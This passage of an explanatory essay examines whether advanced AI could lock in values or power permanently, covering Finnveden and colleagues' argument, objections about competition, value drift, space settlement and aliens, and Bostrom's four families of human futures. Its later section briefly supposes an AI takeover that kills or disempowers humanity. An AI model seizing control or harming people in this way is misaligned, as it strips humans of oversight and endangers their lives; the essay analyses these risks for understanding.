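The most doubtful assumption in the argument is uncontested dominance, because no government has ever come close to ruling the world. Finnveden and colleagues reply that world government has been technically possible only for a short time, so its absence is weak evidence against it. If several powers of about equal strength remained, an institution that preserved its stability by repeatedly resetting its officials, banning better AI models and halting research could soon fall behind one that did none of this. Hendrycks's argument about natural selection would also apply, since traits that helped an AI to win would spread.

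Finnveden and colleagues have two answers. An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to compete hard, so competition might not favour some goals over others. Rivals could also agree on a compromise and jointly build AIs to enforce it, which would solve the old problem that each side may later break a treaty. Both answers depend on good alignment, and the second requires rivals to trust an AI with enough weapons to overpower any of them.

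No one would have to plan for a million years at the outset, either. Leaders frightened by the pace of change might secure a few decades of stability to protect themselves, and later find it easy to extend. Lock-in could then happen gradually, without anyone choosing it at a particular moment.

The argument's authors are least sure about whether an AI's goals would drift. They consider the claims about storing values and defending against rivals fairly solid, but admit that they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might shift. They are most confident that values would stay stable in a civilisation that stays on Earth and stagnates, since it would meet few new situations. They also worry that a hack could do worldwide damage if power were very centralised, just as a single fault could affect every copy of an AI.

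Expansion into space would weaken central control. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so a capital could not govern its distant colonies. Finnveden and colleagues think that values could stay fixed anyway, if every expedition carried the same stable AI and the same rules for settling disagreements. With enough colonies, though, some would probably drift from those values. If each of 10,000 colonies had a 1-in-1,000 chance of drifting, ten would do so on average. Any that spread faster than the rest could end up with a large share of the galaxy.

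But distance can also make divisions permanent, because once groups with different values have left in different directions, nobody can bring them back under a common government. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists widespread space settlement among the developments that could fix the future's course, along with institutions enforced by general AI and the first people who never die of old age. Settlement could therefore make a single world government less likely to last and the first division of territory very hard to undo.

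Hanson (2022) objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power dominating Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last forever. Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as the main exception to their argument. The objection makes little difference to whether AI could produce an end state, because even one million years is more than three times as long as our species has existed.

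Some who take lock-in seriously acknowledge how little supports it. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, calls his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possibilities are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events he has in mind will happen.

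### Why middling conditions might not last

If nobody locks anything in, the world will keep changing. In a 2009 paper, Bostrom considers where such change would eventually lead and sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a permanent plateau, and a "posthuman" condition. He defines the last loosely, so that a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years or any change of similar size would qualify.

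He argues that the two middle families become less likely the further ahead one looks. A civilisation that kept collapsing and recovering would need a cause of collapse strong enough to bring down every advanced society but too weak to kill everyone. If each cycle had a 5% chance of ending in extinction or reaching the posthuman level, the chance of the pattern lasting 100 cycles would be about 0.6%. The pattern could go on forever only if the chance of leaving it shrank quickly enough. For example, if that chance started at 10% and halved each cycle, the pattern would have about an 81% chance of never ending.

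A plateau would also need an explanation. Bostrom thinks the laws of physics allow a posthuman condition, and that people could eventually overcome any difficulty they can divide into manageable steps. People might choose to stop developing technology, but every country and every secret laboratory would have to stop for tens of thousands of years. The one exception he allows is that a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance might decide to keep things as they are.

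Lock-in through AI could create an exception to Bostrom's view that middling conditions eventually end. Finnveden and colleagues point out that repeated chances make lock-in more likely. If society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a condition it could not leave, it would have an even chance of entering one within about 700 years. That condition could be a middling one. Competition, drift and settlement in space count against this, and so support Bostrom's view.

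In his argument, "middling" describes a level of technology, not how well people live. A cruel empire of two trillion people and a paradise of the same size would both count as posthuman, and so would many of the intermediate futures that writers on AI describe. Even if the argument is right, the transformed civilisation could be good, bad or mixed, and humanity might spend thousands of years at a middling level before reaching it.

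### What would be permanent on any view

Human extinction would be permanent whether or not AI can lock anything in, because nothing has to maintain it. A dictatorship has to keep watching its subjects to survive, but humanity would still be gone if the AI that killed everyone broke down a week later. Bostrom mentions that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, but its future would not be humanity's.

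Some smaller losses are just as permanent. Nobody can bring back the dead or a language that died out before anyone recorded it. Knowledge of how to build dangerous AI would be nearly as hard to erase as knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb.

A takeover that left people alive would be less certain to last. The AI's goals might drift, or its copies might fight one another, but neither would necessarily return power to people. Human governments have risen and fallen throughout recorded history without gorillas gaining control of their forests. Humanity could therefore lose control to AI permanently even if no particular AI regime lasted long.

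Rule by a human dictator with obedient machines depends much more on the lock-in argument. If the machines stopped obeying, or a rival power survived, people might regain control as they have after past dictatorships.

Good outcomes are the hardest to make permanent, because a flourishing civilisation can still die out or decline. Bostrom thinks the yearly chance of falling back from a posthuman condition might shrink once people had settled several planets. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability would help protect a good society. Such a society could permanently guarantee a few basic rights, prevent anyone from seizing permanent power, and leave everything else open to voting and moral argument.
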